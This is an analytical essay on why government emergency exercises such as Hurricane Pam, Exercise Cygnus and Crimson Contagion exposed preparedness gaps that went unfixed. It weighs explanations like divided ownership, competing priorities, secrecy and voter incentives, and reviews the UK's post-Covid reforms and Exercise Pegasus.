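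Hallett thought the ranking might have reassured the British government, and that ministers should have asked "prepared for what?" The answer would have been that the UK was prepared to carry out its 2011 strategy.

Researchers have since tested whether countries with higher scores had fewer Covid-19 deaths. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found no correlation early in the pandemic. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that the relationship reversed over time across the UK and the major EU countries. Higher scores went with more deaths per person at first (a correlation of 0.52), had no relationship with deaths by the end of 2020, and went with fewer deaths by July 2021 (−0.55).

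Better-prepared countries count their dead more completely and have older populations, which raises their recorded death rates. After adjusting for both, *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, a 2024 study, found that countries with a 10 per cent higher preparedness score had a death rate about 10 per cent lower after 300 days, though the plausible range was from no difference to almost 20 per cent lower. The index therefore seems to have measured something useful, but a top ranking was weak evidence that a particular government would cope.

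### Hindsight and famous cases

After a disaster, it is easy to find the document that described it. Before Katrina, FEMA had the scenario with 5,000 dead, Pam's scenario with 61,290, and a contractor's paper suggesting that draining New Orleans could take up to a year. If the storm had killed 60,000 people, Pam would now be famous for its precision. Officials in 2004 had to choose among warnings without knowing which would matter.

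Some warnings also turn out to be too pessimistic. The 2009 influenza pandemic was mild for most patients, and the UK never needed many of the vaccines and masks it had stockpiled. Hallett thought this had given British governments a false sense of security.

Hindsight can also affect the people who ran an exercise. At her 2005 talk, Beriwal first said that Pam's medical projection of about 200,000 ill or injured was close to the actual number. She corrected herself later in the session, saying that Pam had projected 175,000 injured and another 200,000 ill, while federal medical teams had treated about 60,000. The safest evidence is therefore what people wrote before the disaster, especially claims that could have been checked at the time, such as the missing bus drivers.

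These exercises are also a biased sample, because they are well known for the disasters that followed them. Suppose 1,000 towns each leave one serious gap unfixed, and each year one town in a hundred has the emergency that exposes it. After a year, ten towns have had a disaster that journalists can trace to a neglected warning, and the other 990 have lost nothing. Anyone who studied only the ten would conclude that neglected warnings always end in disaster.

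The four exercises can therefore show how much harm an open gap may do, but not how often gaps cause harm. A repair can still be justified when the emergency is rare. If the chance of a flood is one in a hundred each year, the river town's £9,000 socket would, on average, recover its cost within a year provided it prevented more than £900,000 of damage in a flood. The selection of cases also makes it harder to explain why officials left gaps open. Even if officials in all of these cases were short of money or staff, that would prove little if those who did fix their gaps were just as short of both.

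## Why were the gaps not fixed?

Officials are nearly always short of money, time and staff, so these shortages contributed to almost every unfixed gap. But the exercises also led to some repairs, and a good explanation should account for why some gaps were closed and others were not. After Pam, Louisiana improved its contraflow scheme but never secured enough buses. After Cygnus, British officials nearly finished a pandemic bill while the plans for social care stalled.

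Hallett named four causes of inaction in the UK: competing demands on resources, bureaucracy, the loss of institutional memory and, as a "possible" cause, a lack of openness. Two other common explanations are that nobody with the power to fix a gap was responsible for it, and that politicians gain little from prevention.

### Money and staff went to nearer risks

One explanation is that officials knew about a gap and meant to close it, but a more urgent problem took the people and the money. The best evidence comes from the follow-up to Cygnus, when Operation Yellowhammer, the planning for a no-deal Brexit, stopped the Readiness Board's meetings for a year. Yellowhammer was unusually large, but smaller interruptions were routine. Roger Hargreaves, who later ran the government's COBR unit, told the Inquiry that at least 32 emergencies since 2009 (roughly two a year) had made the Cabinet Office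 reorder its work. Katharine Hammond said that when emergencies pile up, "of necessity some of the work is set aside". With interruptions this frequent, a programme that needs a quiet year to finish may never be completed.

In Northern Ireland the shortage was permanent. Hallett quotes an internal e-mail of November 2019 that called the position of the civil contingencies branch "dire" and said years of underinvestment had left it "not fit for purpose".

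However, a shortage does not explain why some tasks stopped and others continued. During 2019, British officials kept working on the draft bill but paused the guidance for social care, so somebody had given the bill priority.

Before Katrina, terrorism was the nearer risk, and US government spending on preparedness shifted towards it and away from natural disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) reports that, excluding grants to fire departments, the government spent $1.59 per person on preparing for natural disasters in the three years before the 2000 election and 53 cents in the three years before the 2004 election. Including the fire grants, most of which related to terrorism, total spending roughly doubled between the two periods, to $3.55 per person.

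Local commanders complained about the focus on terrorism to Donahue and Tuohy (2006) for *Lessons We Don't Learn*, a study of why emergency services repeat their mistakes. One fire chief said, "I can't use my resources for the things I know I'll face". The study drew on interviews, reports on real disasters and a day's discussion with 11 senior incident managers. It left out reports on exercises, so its findings apply to Pam, Cygnus and Crimson Contagion only by analogy.

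Lack of money still only partly explains the inaction after Pam. The first follow-up workshop was delayed because FEMA could not find $15,000 for travel, and a senior person in either government could probably have found that much. Lack of money explains even less about Crimson Contagion, because the fixes that officials could have finished in five months, such as a legal opinion or a standard form for requesting supplies, would have cost very little.

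### Nobody with the power to fix the gap owned it

A gap can stay open because it was assigned to people who cannot close it and nobody who can has accepted the job. This explanation fits all three exercises fairly well and accounts for many of the repairs.

After Pam, people mostly fixed what they already controlled. Jesse St. Amant could rewrite his own parish's hurricane plan, state transport officials could redesign the contraflow lanes, and rescue crews could adopt the lily-pad method without asking anyone to pay for it. But the city, the state, FEMA and several private companies had to agree on who would supply buses, and the workshop's timeline assigned them to "Local/State/Federal".

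Donahue and Tuohy found the same fault in New Orleans's own evacuation plan, which did not make clear who was responsible for the evacuation. Some people with jobs under the plan did not know they had them. Donahue and Tuohy consider such plans common. They suggest that because assigning a job also assigns authority and money, agencies avoid arguing over it when no disaster is pressing and settle on vague wording that everyone can sign.

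The UK's Readiness Board listed the departments nominally responsible for each task. This arrangement suited the draft bill, which officials could write themselves, but not social care, where two departments shared the task and private companies ran much of the sector.

Health checks at the border show how a gap can persist when several organisations share responsibility for it. In 2017 Public Health England reviewed its work at ports and found that responsibility was divided among its own staff, the animal health agency, Border Force, local councils and the NHS. No document explained how they should work together. Public Health England led work on a description of everyone's roles, but it could not make the others act on it. Jenny Harries, who later ran its successor, told the Inquiry that border controls were among the "wicked issues" that Public Health England could not resolve alone.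 In November 2019 the Department of Health and Social Care agreed to a programme of emergency plans, exercises and quarantine facilities at ports, but Covid-19 arrived before it was finished.

Mass testing was a similar case. Duncan Selbie, the head of Public Health England, told the Inquiry that his agency's job was to develop a test and pass it to laboratories, mainly in the NHS. The agency had never planned to carry out mass testing, and it could do everything it saw as its job without providing it. According to Hallett, the entire British system could handle only small numbers of cases.

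Assigning a gap to an owner did not always get it fixed. The guidance on excess deaths had an owner, but officials missed every deadline they set for it.

One finding of Crimson Contagion was that HHS lacked the authority to direct or pay other departments. It could only ask Congress and the White House budget office for a $10 billion fund. But HHS could have introduced a standard request form itself, and in February 2020 the White House took weeks to ask Congress for money even though it had the authority to do so. Lack of authority therefore explains the largest American gaps better than the small ones.

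### Plans and meetings replaced capability

A responder told Donahue and Tuohy that writing after-action reports "gives us the sense that we learned lessons", but that nobody then builds those lessons into training. Hallett similarly concluded that British exercise reports had become "an end in themselves". Exercises between 2003 and 2016 repeatedly raised the same problems with testing, isolation, hospital and care capacity, and borders. She found that officials responded with more documents and procedures, and used jargon and euphemism to disguise unfinished tasks.

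The sociologist Lee Clarke goes further in *Mission Improbable* (1999), arguing that the purpose of some plans is to convince an audience that experts are in control. He studied plans for tasks that nobody knew how to do, such as evacuating Long Island after a nuclear accident or recovering ten million gallons of oil from the sea. He calls these plans "fantasy documents" because they make promises with no basis in experience. The US Postal Service, for example, had a plan for delivering mail after a nuclear war, with lines of succession and means of transport. According to Guillén's (2001) review of the book, members of Congress asked who would be left to write or read letters.

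In *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland (2009) applied the idea to reports written after disasters, arguing that they often serve to prove that someone in authority has "done something". He gave the White House's report on Katrina as an example in a summary for The Society Pages. He distinguished such reports from careful investigations that change nothing because of cost, delay or political opposition.

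The Cygnus report belongs in that separate category, because a document meant to reassure people would be unlikely to describe the country's plans as "not sufficient". The reassurance came later, from the board that officials set up to deal with the findings. Its existence persuaded Matt Hancock that "essentially everything was in hand". Guillén thought Clarke had left open whether fantasy documents are merely useless or make matters worse, and suspected that they make matters worse because people who believe in a plan become less watchful. Hancock's evidence supports this, though he also had an interest in telling the Inquiry that others had reassured him.

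Writing a document was sometimes the right fix, as when the UK needed an emergency law and guidance for care homes. But it was a poor substitute when the gap was physical, as with hospital surge capacity. Officials marked that lesson complete based on internal briefing papers.

Writing plans also helped with only some of the gaps that the Hurricane Pam exercise exposed. New Orleans had no plan for the days after a catastrophic flood, so drafting one was useful, and rescuers used parts of it. The draft transport plan arrived two days before Katrina's landfall, and a plan could not supply bus drivers. After Crimson Contagion, HHS was slow to finish its report, but an early draft already contained the main findings, so the delay did not stop anyone from acting on them.

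### Staff turnover erased memory

Hallett listed the loss of institutional knowledge as a separate cause. Ministers and officials change jobs often and take their knowledge with them, and their successors have no simple place to look it up. This is plausible over the 13 years of British exercises she examined. The Cygnus evaluators had noticed that staff relied on colleagues' memories of swine flu.

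This explanation fits the three years after Cygnus much less well. Hammond ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat from August 2016 to August 2020, so she was there for the exercise, the follow-up and the first months of the pandemic. Christopher Wormald was the health department's top civil servant throughout. Boris Johnson had attended the ministerial meeting about Cygnus in February 2017, and Hancock, who was new, had heard about the exercise. Claas Kirchhelle, an expert witness, told the Inquiry that one of the most worrying things was how well known the weaknesses already were.

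The ministers' subcommittee never met after February 2017, and by January 2020 the government had in effect abolished it. Even a minister who remembered Cygnus well therefore had no meeting at which to ask about it.

Pam is one clear case of harm from turnover. Louisiana's chief planner, Fontenot, left before he could bring the state's agencies together to fill the gaps in the drafts. He joined the contractor that was writing the drafts, so his knowledge was not lost, but the state no longer had him to convene its agencies.

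Staff turnover cannot explain why the gaps found in Crimson Contagion were not fixed. Robert Kadlec, who had directed the exercise, was still in his post when the pandemic came only five months later.

### Secrecy kept the findings from people who could have acted or objected

The evidence for secrecy is strongest in the UK. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the Cygnus report only in 2020, as a result of another body's legal proceedings. It did not learn about Exercise Alice, the coronavirus rehearsal, until autumn 2022. Its chief executive, Mark Lloyd, told the Inquiry that knowing about issues such as the importance of quarantine "would have changed what we were doing in our local planning".

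Peters, in *Lloyd*, a news report for the local government magazine The MJ, made the stronger claim that officials had kept the lessons secret from local government. That goes a little too far, because the exercise report's distribution list included every local resilience forum, officials meant to put the report on a shared website for emergency planners, and forum representatives joined the follow-up through four workshops in early 2018. Some council staff must have known a good deal about the lessons, even though the association that could have spoken for all of them did not.

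According to Hallett, private care homes and the Royal College of Nursing did not get the findings either. This omission was probably more harmful. The NHS's plan for a severe pandemic relied on moving hospital patients into social care. Care home owners could have told officials how many places they had, and they had good reason to object if the plan assumed more. They could not have paid for extra capacity, but they could have made it harder for the department to drop the work without outsiders noticing.

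The Hurricane Pam exercise shows that publicity was not enough to get the gaps fixed. FEMA had publicised both the exercise and the number of people in the New Orleans area without transport, but the buses needed to evacuate them still did not come.

HHS restricted the Crimson Contagion findings, which kept them from the press and most hospitals. Earlier publication would probably have changed little, because there was only time for quick repairs before the pandemic, and the officials who could have made them had been at the exercise.

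Publishing reports can also make them less useful. Donahue and Tuohy found that fear of blame already led agencies to cut detail from their reports until the lessons were too vague to act on. Evaluators who expect journalists to read their work may write even more cautiously.

### Politicians gain little from prevention

Healy and Malhotra set out to measure whether American voters reward preparation for disasters. They combined the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending records and estimates of disaster damage, for almost all of the country's 3,141 counties. They counted payments such as compensation for lost crops as relief, and items such as flood control and hurricane planning as preparedness. Their basic model was:

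vote share of the president's party = county effect + year effect + *b*₁ × damage + *b*₂ × relief + *b*₃ × preparedness + *b*₄ × previous vote share

The county effect removes permanent differences between counties, such as some always voting Republican. The year effect removes whatever affected the whole country in that election. The model then tests whether the president's party did better than usual in a county that had received more money than usual over the previous three years. The spending figures are logarithms of dollars per person, so the model measures the effect of proportional increases.

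Disaster relief spending won votes for the president's party, while preparedness spending had no detectable effect. A county where relief rose from $1 to $10 per person gave the party about 0.77 percentage points more of the vote, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. The federal government also spent far more on relief, averaging $3.05 billion a year between 1985 and 2004, compared with $195 million on preparedness.

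Healy and Malhotra also estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in damage. A 1 per cent increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles was associated with 0.105 per cent less damage in the next. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so an extra $6.7 million of spending saved about $49 million, or $7.37 per dollar, in a single cycle. Flood defences last longer than that, which brought the total to about $15 after allowing for interest and wear. This is an average over the projects that the government chose to fund. If it funded the best ones first, the next project would save less.

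The only relief voters rewarded was payments to individuals. Collective relief, such as money for clearing debris, won no more votes than preparedness did. Voters may therefore have been responding to money they received themselves more than showing a preference for relief over prevention. Delayed benefits do not fully explain why voters did not reward preparedness, since preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term earned no reward either.

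In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) challenged the conclusion that voters do not value prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69 per cent wanted the government to put prevention before relief and 20 per cent wanted the reverse. Respondents also judged imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention improved a governor's chances 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief did.

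The survey samples were not random samples of the population. People may also be more generous in a survey than in a polling booth, so the study looked at real ballots between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved nine of the 11 disaster preparedness measures that state legislatures put on general election ballots, a slightly higher rate than for measures from legislatures overall. Eleven measures is a small sample, and some of the votes came soon after a disaster.

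The two studies can be reconciled because the survey told people what the governor had spent, whereas most voters in the real elections had probably never heard of the flood-control project in their county. Gilens and colleagues suggest this themselves, and cite research in which state legislators underestimated how much their constituents cared about prevention. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short advised officials that a backlash was unlikely if the spending was not wasteful, had support from both parties and came with an explanation of the losses it would avoid.

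Even well-informed voters might not solve the problem. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) built a mathematical model in which voters are fully rational but know less about politicians' motives than the politicians themselves. In the model, voters are certain that incumbents spend too little on prevention but still re-elect them at very high rates.

Secrecy makes the incentive worse. If the public has never heard of a gap, a minister can expect no credit for closing it and, until the disaster comes, no criticism for leaving it open.

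Among the three exercises, Crimson Contagion fits this explanation best. Congress had put no new money into HHS's emergency fund since 1999, yet it had repeatedly paid to respond to outbreaks once they began. Malhotra argued on the political science site Good Authority that the same incentive plausibly explains much of the United States' poor preparation for a pandemic. The voting data also cover the period of Pam, and the theory would predict the fall in spending on natural disasters. But budget rules better explain FEMA's failure to find $15,000 for travel, which did not involve a politician weighing up votes. For Cygnus, the theory is only a plausible guess, because the evidence about voters comes from the United States.

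### How the explanations compare

These causes reinforce one another. A politician who expects no reward for prevention has little reason to take on a gap that nobody is responsible for, and an official without political support will lose staff to the next emergency. Lack of ownership is the best explanation overall, and turnover is the weakest. Lack of ownership fits the largest gaps in all three cases and also explains why people managed to fix other gaps.

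| Explanation | Hurricane Pam | Exercise Cygnus | Crimson Contagion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money and staff went to nearer risks | Partly: terrorism took priority, but some missing sums were tiny | Well, though it does not explain why the bill continued and social care stopped | Poorly: the quick repairs were cheap |
| Nobody with the power to fix the gap owned it | Well: buses needed several governments to agree | Well for social care, poorly for the guidance on deaths | Well for money and authority, poorly for the request form |
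| Plans and meetings replaced capability | Partly: the drafts helped rescuers but supplied no buses | Well for hospital surge, poorly for the bill | Partly: the final report took nearly four months |
| Staff turnover erased memory | Partly: the state's chief planner left | Poorly: senior officials stayed | Poorly: the exercise's director was still in his post |
| Secrecy kept findings from those who could have acted or objected | Poorly: FEMA publicised the danger | Partly: care homes and the councils' association did not see the report | Partly: the report was restricted, but the main officials knew the findings |
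| Politicians gain little from prevention | Partly: it fits the fall in spending but not the travel money | Plausible, but the voting evidence is American | Well: Congress paid for outbreaks only after they began |

### When is it reasonable to leave a gap open?

Leaving a gap open may not have been a failure, though all of these explanations treat it as one. Money spent preparing for a rare disaster is not available for hospitals this winter or for preparing for a more likely one. Hallett accepted that elected politicians must make these choices. She also wrote that investing in mass testing before Covid-19 would "plainly have been worthwhile", given the devastation that followed. She may well be right, but her argument relies on knowing that the pandemic happened. In 2017 an official would have had to weigh the cost against a disaster that might not come for decades.

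Suppose a disaster has a 2 per cent chance of happening in any year, and fixing a gap would avert £50 billion of loss when it does. On average, the fix is worth 2 per cent of £50 billion, or £1 billion a year. The country should buy it if it costs £200 million a year, but could reasonably leave the gap open if it costs £1.5 billion. That decision would still have been reasonable if the disaster struck the following month.

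A minister who stays for two years, however, has only about a 4 per cent chance of facing the disaster, because the chance of getting through both years without it is 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96 per cent. If the minister buys the fix at £200 million a year, they will spend £400 million and most likely leave office with nothing visible to show for it. An official who stays for 25 years has about a 40 per cent chance of seeing the disaster, although the fix is worth the same to the country in either case.

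The same arithmetic can justify a pause. Stopping the £200 million fix for a year costs the country £800 million on average. Suppose the staff could spend that year on another danger, one with a 30 per cent chance of causing £5 billion of avoidable loss. Moving them would save £1.5 billion on average, more than the pause would cost. Ministers could defend moving staff to Yellowhammer in this way, since a no-deal exit had a date and many people thought it likely.

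Whether a fix is worth buying depends heavily on guesses. If the yearly chance of the disaster is 0.4 per cent instead of 2 per cent, the cheaper fix only breaks even. If the fix averts half as much loss as its designers promised, its value halves. On the other hand, averaging counts one loss of £50 billion as no worse than fifty losses of £1 billion, and most people would pay extra to avoid the single catastrophe. Two careful officials could therefore reasonably disagree about whether to buy the fix.

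A recorded decision to accept a risk would give those reasons, name the person who made it, and state the assumed chance and loss, the cost of the fix and the review date. Others could then challenge the figures, and if the danger grew, the person named would know which decision to reopen. A gap left open by default has no such record, although it would cause the same harm in a disaster as one accepted on the record. Leaving it open by default is more comfortable for a minister with a 4 per cent chance of facing the consequences, because a signed decision can still cause trouble after the minister has left office.

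In one case, the planners of the Hurricane Pam exercise came close to deliberately accepting a risk. They left out evacuation before landfall because they believed that other plans covered it. This reason turned out to be weak, but they could explain it to senators afterwards, and the senators could examine it. By contrast, nobody ever decided to accept the risk that New Orleans would not have enough bus drivers in a hurricane.

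The British records are harder to classify. The Readiness Board's list of tasks to pause and the Civil Contingencies Secretariat's message to a minister in January 2019 both recorded how officials would use their time. The message, as Hallett quotes it, did not name the gaps that would stay open or estimate the harm they might do. Ministers could have learned from the progress report, which officials never sent, that care homes still had no pandemic guidance. Emma Reed had a serious reason for the pause, that preparing the care sector for a no-deal Brexit mattered more, but she gave it to the Inquiry after the pandemic.

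In the United States, HHS wanted $10 billion for a pandemic, but Congress had put no new money into the emergency fund for twenty years. The gap stayed open by default, not because Congress had considered the sum and rejected it. Leaving the fund as it was required neither a vote nor a stated reason.

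## When have exercise findings been acted on, and do newer rules make that likelier?

Officials have acted on findings mainly when the organisation that held the exercise could fix the problem itself, or when a recent disaster had pushed several organisations into cooperating, though neither condition guarantees action. Since Covid-19 the British government has promised to publish the results of its largest exercises, and it has already assigned the early findings of the latest one to departments, with target dates. But the new arrangements give those departments little extra money or power. In the United States, a 2006 law requires FEMA to track corrective actions, but not to ensure that anyone completes them.

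### Three cases in which action followed

In 1978 the US Defense Department held Nifty Nugget, a 21-day exercise in which two dozen military commands rehearsed mobilising all US forces for a war in Europe. Seck (2025), in *What is Nifty Nugget?*, reports that after major failures of planning, communication and logistics, up to half a million troops arrived late and the United States suffered 400,000 simulated casualties.

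The armed services ran separate commands for air, sea and land transport, and no commander was in charge of all three. In 1979 the department set up a Joint Deployment Agency to fit their plans together, but the agency could not make the transport commands change anything. Federal law also impeded a merger until Congress changed it in 1986. The US Transportation Command followed in 1987, nine years after the Nifty Nugget exercise, but it did not gain full control of military transport in peacetime until 1992, after the Gulf War. Seck credits the exercise with helping to prompt the new command, and this partial credit is fair because so much else happened in between.

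South Korea's disease control agency got results much faster. In December 2019 it held a tabletop exercise about a family returning from China with an unknown pneumonia, and its experts worked out how they would identify the cause and develop a test. By the agency's own account, they used this work within weeks, when Covid-19 reached the country in January 2020. The timing and the close match between the scenario and the real disease were luck. But most of the participants were also the people who would do the work, so they could start without a new budget or another department's consent. They also had the laboratory network South Korea had built after its 2015 MERS outbreak. No tabletop exercise could have produced that network in a month, so the experience of MERS probably contributed more to the agency's quick response than the exercise did.

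New Orleans acted on a lesson from a real flood rather than an exercise. In 2008, before Hurricane Gustav, the city helped people without transport to leave, in what The Lens' *FEMA failures in Katrina aftermath serve as stark warning* calls its first successful city-assisted evacuation. The city had agreements in place to use trains and aircraft, whereas three years earlier FEMA had ignored or mishandled an offer of Amtrak trains. The agreements came out of efforts to improve communication with FEMA and other agencies by Stephen Murphy, who was working for the city's newly formed emergency office by 2006.

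Officials at the July 2005 workshop had failed to solve much the same problem. The geography had not changed, but after Katrina no government involved could treat evacuating people without cars as a detail to sort out later.

### Power to make the repair, or a recent disaster?

The table sets these three cases beside three in which the repair stalled.

| Case | Could the organiser make the repair itself? | Had a disaster just occurred? | Result |
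|---|---|---|---|
| Nifty Nugget: military transport | Partly; a merger also needed Congress | No | A new command after nine years |
| South Korea, December 2019: identifying an unknown disease | Yes | MERS, four years earlier | Used within weeks |
| New Orleans: evacuation before Gustav | No; it needed several governments and a railway | Katrina, three years earlier | Agreements and a successful evacuation |
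| Hurricane Pam: buses | No | Only a near miss, in 1998 | Too few buses and drivers |
| Exercise Alice: paper on South Korea's response to MERS | Yes | Only abroad | Never finished |
| Exercise Cygnus: social care capacity | No; private companies ran much of the sector | The mild pandemic of 2009 | Plans paused |

Exercise Alice suggests that having the authority to act on a finding is not enough. The Department of Health needed nobody's permission to write a briefing paper, but it still did not finish one. British officials had only read about the MERS outbreak that their South Korean counterparts had dealt with directly.

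Gustav is an exception of the opposite kind, because the evacuation happened even though the city could not have arranged it alone. A disaster that has hurt or embarrassed every party whose help is needed seems able to make up for divided responsibility, at least for a while. A near miss has less effect. After Hurricane Georges missed New Orleans, Louisiana's planners waited more than five years for money.

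Nifty Nugget is the only one of the three successes that did not follow a recent disaster, and its findings took by far the longest to act on. But it had an advantage over Pam because the Secretary of Defense had authority over most of the organisations that had to change. Fontenot, Louisiana's planner, had no comparable official to appeal to except the president.

Six cases are too few to show when exercise findings get acted on, especially since three were chosen because action followed. But they suggest that people who have been through a disaster mostly prepare for the same kind again, as with Gustav, which was another hurricane heading for the same city. Exercises are most valuable for emergencies that have not yet happened, but nobody has had the painful experience of those that pushes people to fix problems. Rules about exercises are meant to supply some of that pressure.

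### What the Covid-19 Inquiry asked for

Hallett made ten recommendations in July 2024, several of them directly about exercises and their follow-up. The UK Government (2025) replied on 16 January 2025 that it "broadly agrees" with the ten, though the details of its reply were more reserved.

| Hallett's recommendation | The government's reply |
|---|---|
| A UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, from the first outbreak to repeated waves | Agreed to regular exercises and scheduled one for 2025, without committing to the three-year interval |
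| A published report within three months of every civil emergency exercise | Agreed to publish for Tier 1 exercises, which might take up to 12 months |
| A published action plan within six months, showing who will take each step | Pointed to its guidance, which recommends agreeing a plan within six months |
| A report to Parliament at least every three years, including the cost of accepting each risk compared with reducing it | Kept its existing annual statement and promised to review the format |
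| "Red teams" from outside government to challenge plans | Agreed that red teams are useful and planned one for the 2025 exercise |
| An independent statutory body to advise on preparedness and assess it, with an interim version within 12 months | Accepted the need for independent advice, and promised more work on how to provide it |

Ministers had a reasonable argument against fixing a three-year interval between pandemic exercises. They plan one Tier 1 exercise a year from 2024 to 2028, and a fixed interval would give two of those five to pandemics. The UK also has to rehearse other national emergencies, and favouring pandemics would repeat, on a smaller scale, the American mistake of rehearsing one kind of danger at the expense of the rest.

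The promise to publish covers only Tier 1 exercises, and that limit is harder to defend. Only three health bodies took part in Exercise Alice, so the promise probably would not have covered it. Smaller exercises like Alice are the most easily forgotten, and their reports are shorter and quicker to write.

Ministers attributed the 12 months to the time needed to debrief, evaluate and clear a report on a very large exercise. The full report may need that long, but HHS drafted the main findings of Crimson Contagion within about two months. A government could publish the main findings early and the full evaluation later, which is roughly what British officials did next.

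Hallett recommended that each report to Parliament list the advice the government had accepted or rejected, and compare the economic and social costs of living with a risk with those of reducing it. This would have forced ministers to put on record any decision to leave a gap open, with their reasons. The government already made a statement every year, which is more often than Hallett asked, but its reply did not commit to comparing these costs, which was the most useful part of the recommendation.

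The government also declined to abolish the "lead government department" model, under which the department that handles a subject day to day is also responsible for preparing for emergencies in it. Hallett wanted the Cabinet Office to take over preparing for emergencies that affect the whole country. Ministers answered that the lead department understands its sector best, and gave the Cabinet Office a larger role alongside it. It is hard to predict which arrangement would work better. A strong Cabinet Office could settle an argument between two departments over social care, for example, but a Cabinet Office official co-chaired the board on which the social care work stalled.

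Oversight by ministers and senior officials has improved in other respects. After Cygnus, the ministers' subcommittee stopped meeting. In July 2024 the prime minister created a Cabinet committee on resilience with the health secretary as a standing member, and senior officials from across government now meet monthly at the level below it. Hallett had asked for the prime minister or a deputy to chair the ministers' committee, but the job went to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a minister in the Cabinet Office.

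The government responded to Hallett's proposal for an independent body by arguing that it must always remain accountable for policy and spending. That is true, but the body would only have advised and assessed. Her deadline for an interim version passed in July 2025. A year later, a member of the House of Lords was still calling for an arm's-length organisation similar to the Climate Change Committee, which checks progress on climate policy. Westminster Brief reports that the speaker described its task as "marking the Government's homework".

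### Exercise Pegasus

Exercise Pegasus, the pandemic exercise of 2025, was the first large test of these promises. *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025), a written ministerial statement from the Department of Health and Social Care, called it the largest simulation of a pandemic in British history. Every government department took part, along with the devolved governments and local resilience forums. Each main day dealt with one phase: the emergence of the disease (18 September), attempts to contain it (9 October), and efforts to limit the damage once it had spread (30 October). Live play ended on 5 November, and officials planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for 2026.

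The disease was a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. According to the UK Government's *Introduction and principles (UK wide)* (2026), the planners chose something unlike earlier pandemics so that officials would not simply rehearse the last pandemic.

Unlike Cygnus, Pegasus let officials practise stopping the virus. Eight local resilience forums had taken part in Cygnus, whereas the organisers of Pegasus asked all 38 in England to take part, as Marsh told the board of NHS England in *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus*. One official objective was to examine how far the government had absorbed the lessons of earlier exercises and outbreaks. Pegasus was in effect the national re-test that Covid-19 had prevented in 2020.

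The re-test was limited: the forums took part by completing a workbook, and NHS England did not expect its regional teams to ask hospitals and other providers for anything more. A workbook can show that a council does not know whom to call, but it is much less likely to show how many extra beds a hospital could staff, which was one of the most serious questions left over from Cygnus. Marsh acknowledged that the objectives covered selected parts of the country's arrangements where useful learning was likely, not all of them.

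In the House of Lords in January 2026, Baroness Finn raised another limitation, that Pegasus took place on separate days weeks apart, whereas a real pandemic is relentless and wears people out. The minister, Baroness Anderson, replied that much of the purpose was to get processes in place and make sure people knew one another, which they had not always done during Covid-19. She said that 6,000 professionals took part in each phase and that 2,000 members of the public contributed through surveys and focus groups (Hansard, 2026). Both speakers have a point, because fatigue would matter a great deal to a finding about staffing but little to one about who is allowed to take a decision.

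### Has the report appeared?

Under Hallett's timetable, counted from the end of live play, the report on Pegasus was due in early February 2026 and the action plan in early May. The government instead promised the full report for winter 2026, at least a year after live play ended and so at or beyond its own 12-month limit. It could answer that the exercise would not be over until the recovery phase, planned for summer 2026. Even counting from then, a report in December or later would miss Hallett's three-month deadline.

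The full report did not appear to be out at the beginning of December 2026, but winter had barely begun, so the promise was not yet broken. The page introducing the UK Government's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026) gave the date as "in winter 2026", while the strategy itself also used "by winter".

But ahead of the full report, officials put early findings into that strategy, which they published on 25 March 2026, less than five months after live play. This was a large improvement on Cygnus, whose findings took almost four years to reach the public.

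### What the early findings led to

The English part of the strategy (UK Government, 2026) lists actions for the early findings, and most of these actions have a department and an indicative date.

| Early finding from Pegasus | Planned action | Responsible | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making roles needed to be clearer | Publish what each lead department must do | Cabinet Office | By March 2027 |
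| Local bodies needed clearer guidance | Define their role in a pandemic | Health department, Cabinet Office and the department for local government | 2027–28 |
| Departments must coordinate which workers get protective equipment first | Agree a model for buying it and sharing it out | Cabinet Office and health department | 2027–28 |
| Infection control guidance was unclear, above all for adult social care | Put the guidance in one online resource | Health department, with the UK Health Security Agency | 2027–28 |
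| Too little capacity for fit-testing, which checks that a mask seals against the wearer's face | "Explore" ways to improve it | Health department and NHS England | 2027–28 |

The list of planned actions is now public, so anyone outside government can ask in 2028 whether they were carried out. Care homes and nurses had no such list after Cygnus. Some of the actions include a re-test. For instance, the health department has committed to testing its plans for distributing protective equipment at least once a year.

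Other entries are weaker. One action is to "explore" fit-testing, which officials could do for two years and truthfully report as complete while care workers still had masks that did not fit. Several actions are shared between two or three departments, as the work on social care was when it stalled the first time.

Some of the gaps are also ones that Cygnus had found. In 2025, nine years after Cygnus, the Cabinet Office wrote the "concept of operations" that the exercise had called for, at least for central government. Pegasus then found that roles were still not clear enough, particularly for local bodies. The strategy promises a pandemic action plan for adult social care, due in 2027–28, more than ten years after Cygnus. A plan for getting patients out of hospital safely is due earlier, in March 2027.

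Officials have again set an early deadline for a bill, and intend to draft an "All Pandemic Hazards Bill" by March 2027. Ministers could choose which of its sections to use according to how the disease spreads. The earlier draft influenza bill lacked some of the powers needed for Covid-19. As after Cygnus, a bill the department can draft itself looks likelier to be finished on time than a change in how thousands of care homes operate.

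Funding is uncertain, especially locally. The government has put about £1 billion into health protection for the current spending period, but later funding depends on future spending reviews. Lord Scriven told the Lords that the local forums felt clearer about their roles after Pegasus but could not afford to keep the staff who had trained for it. Baroness Anderson pointed to £460 million of long-term investment in health and a pilot scheme for the forums, and hoped any further funding questions would follow (Hansard).

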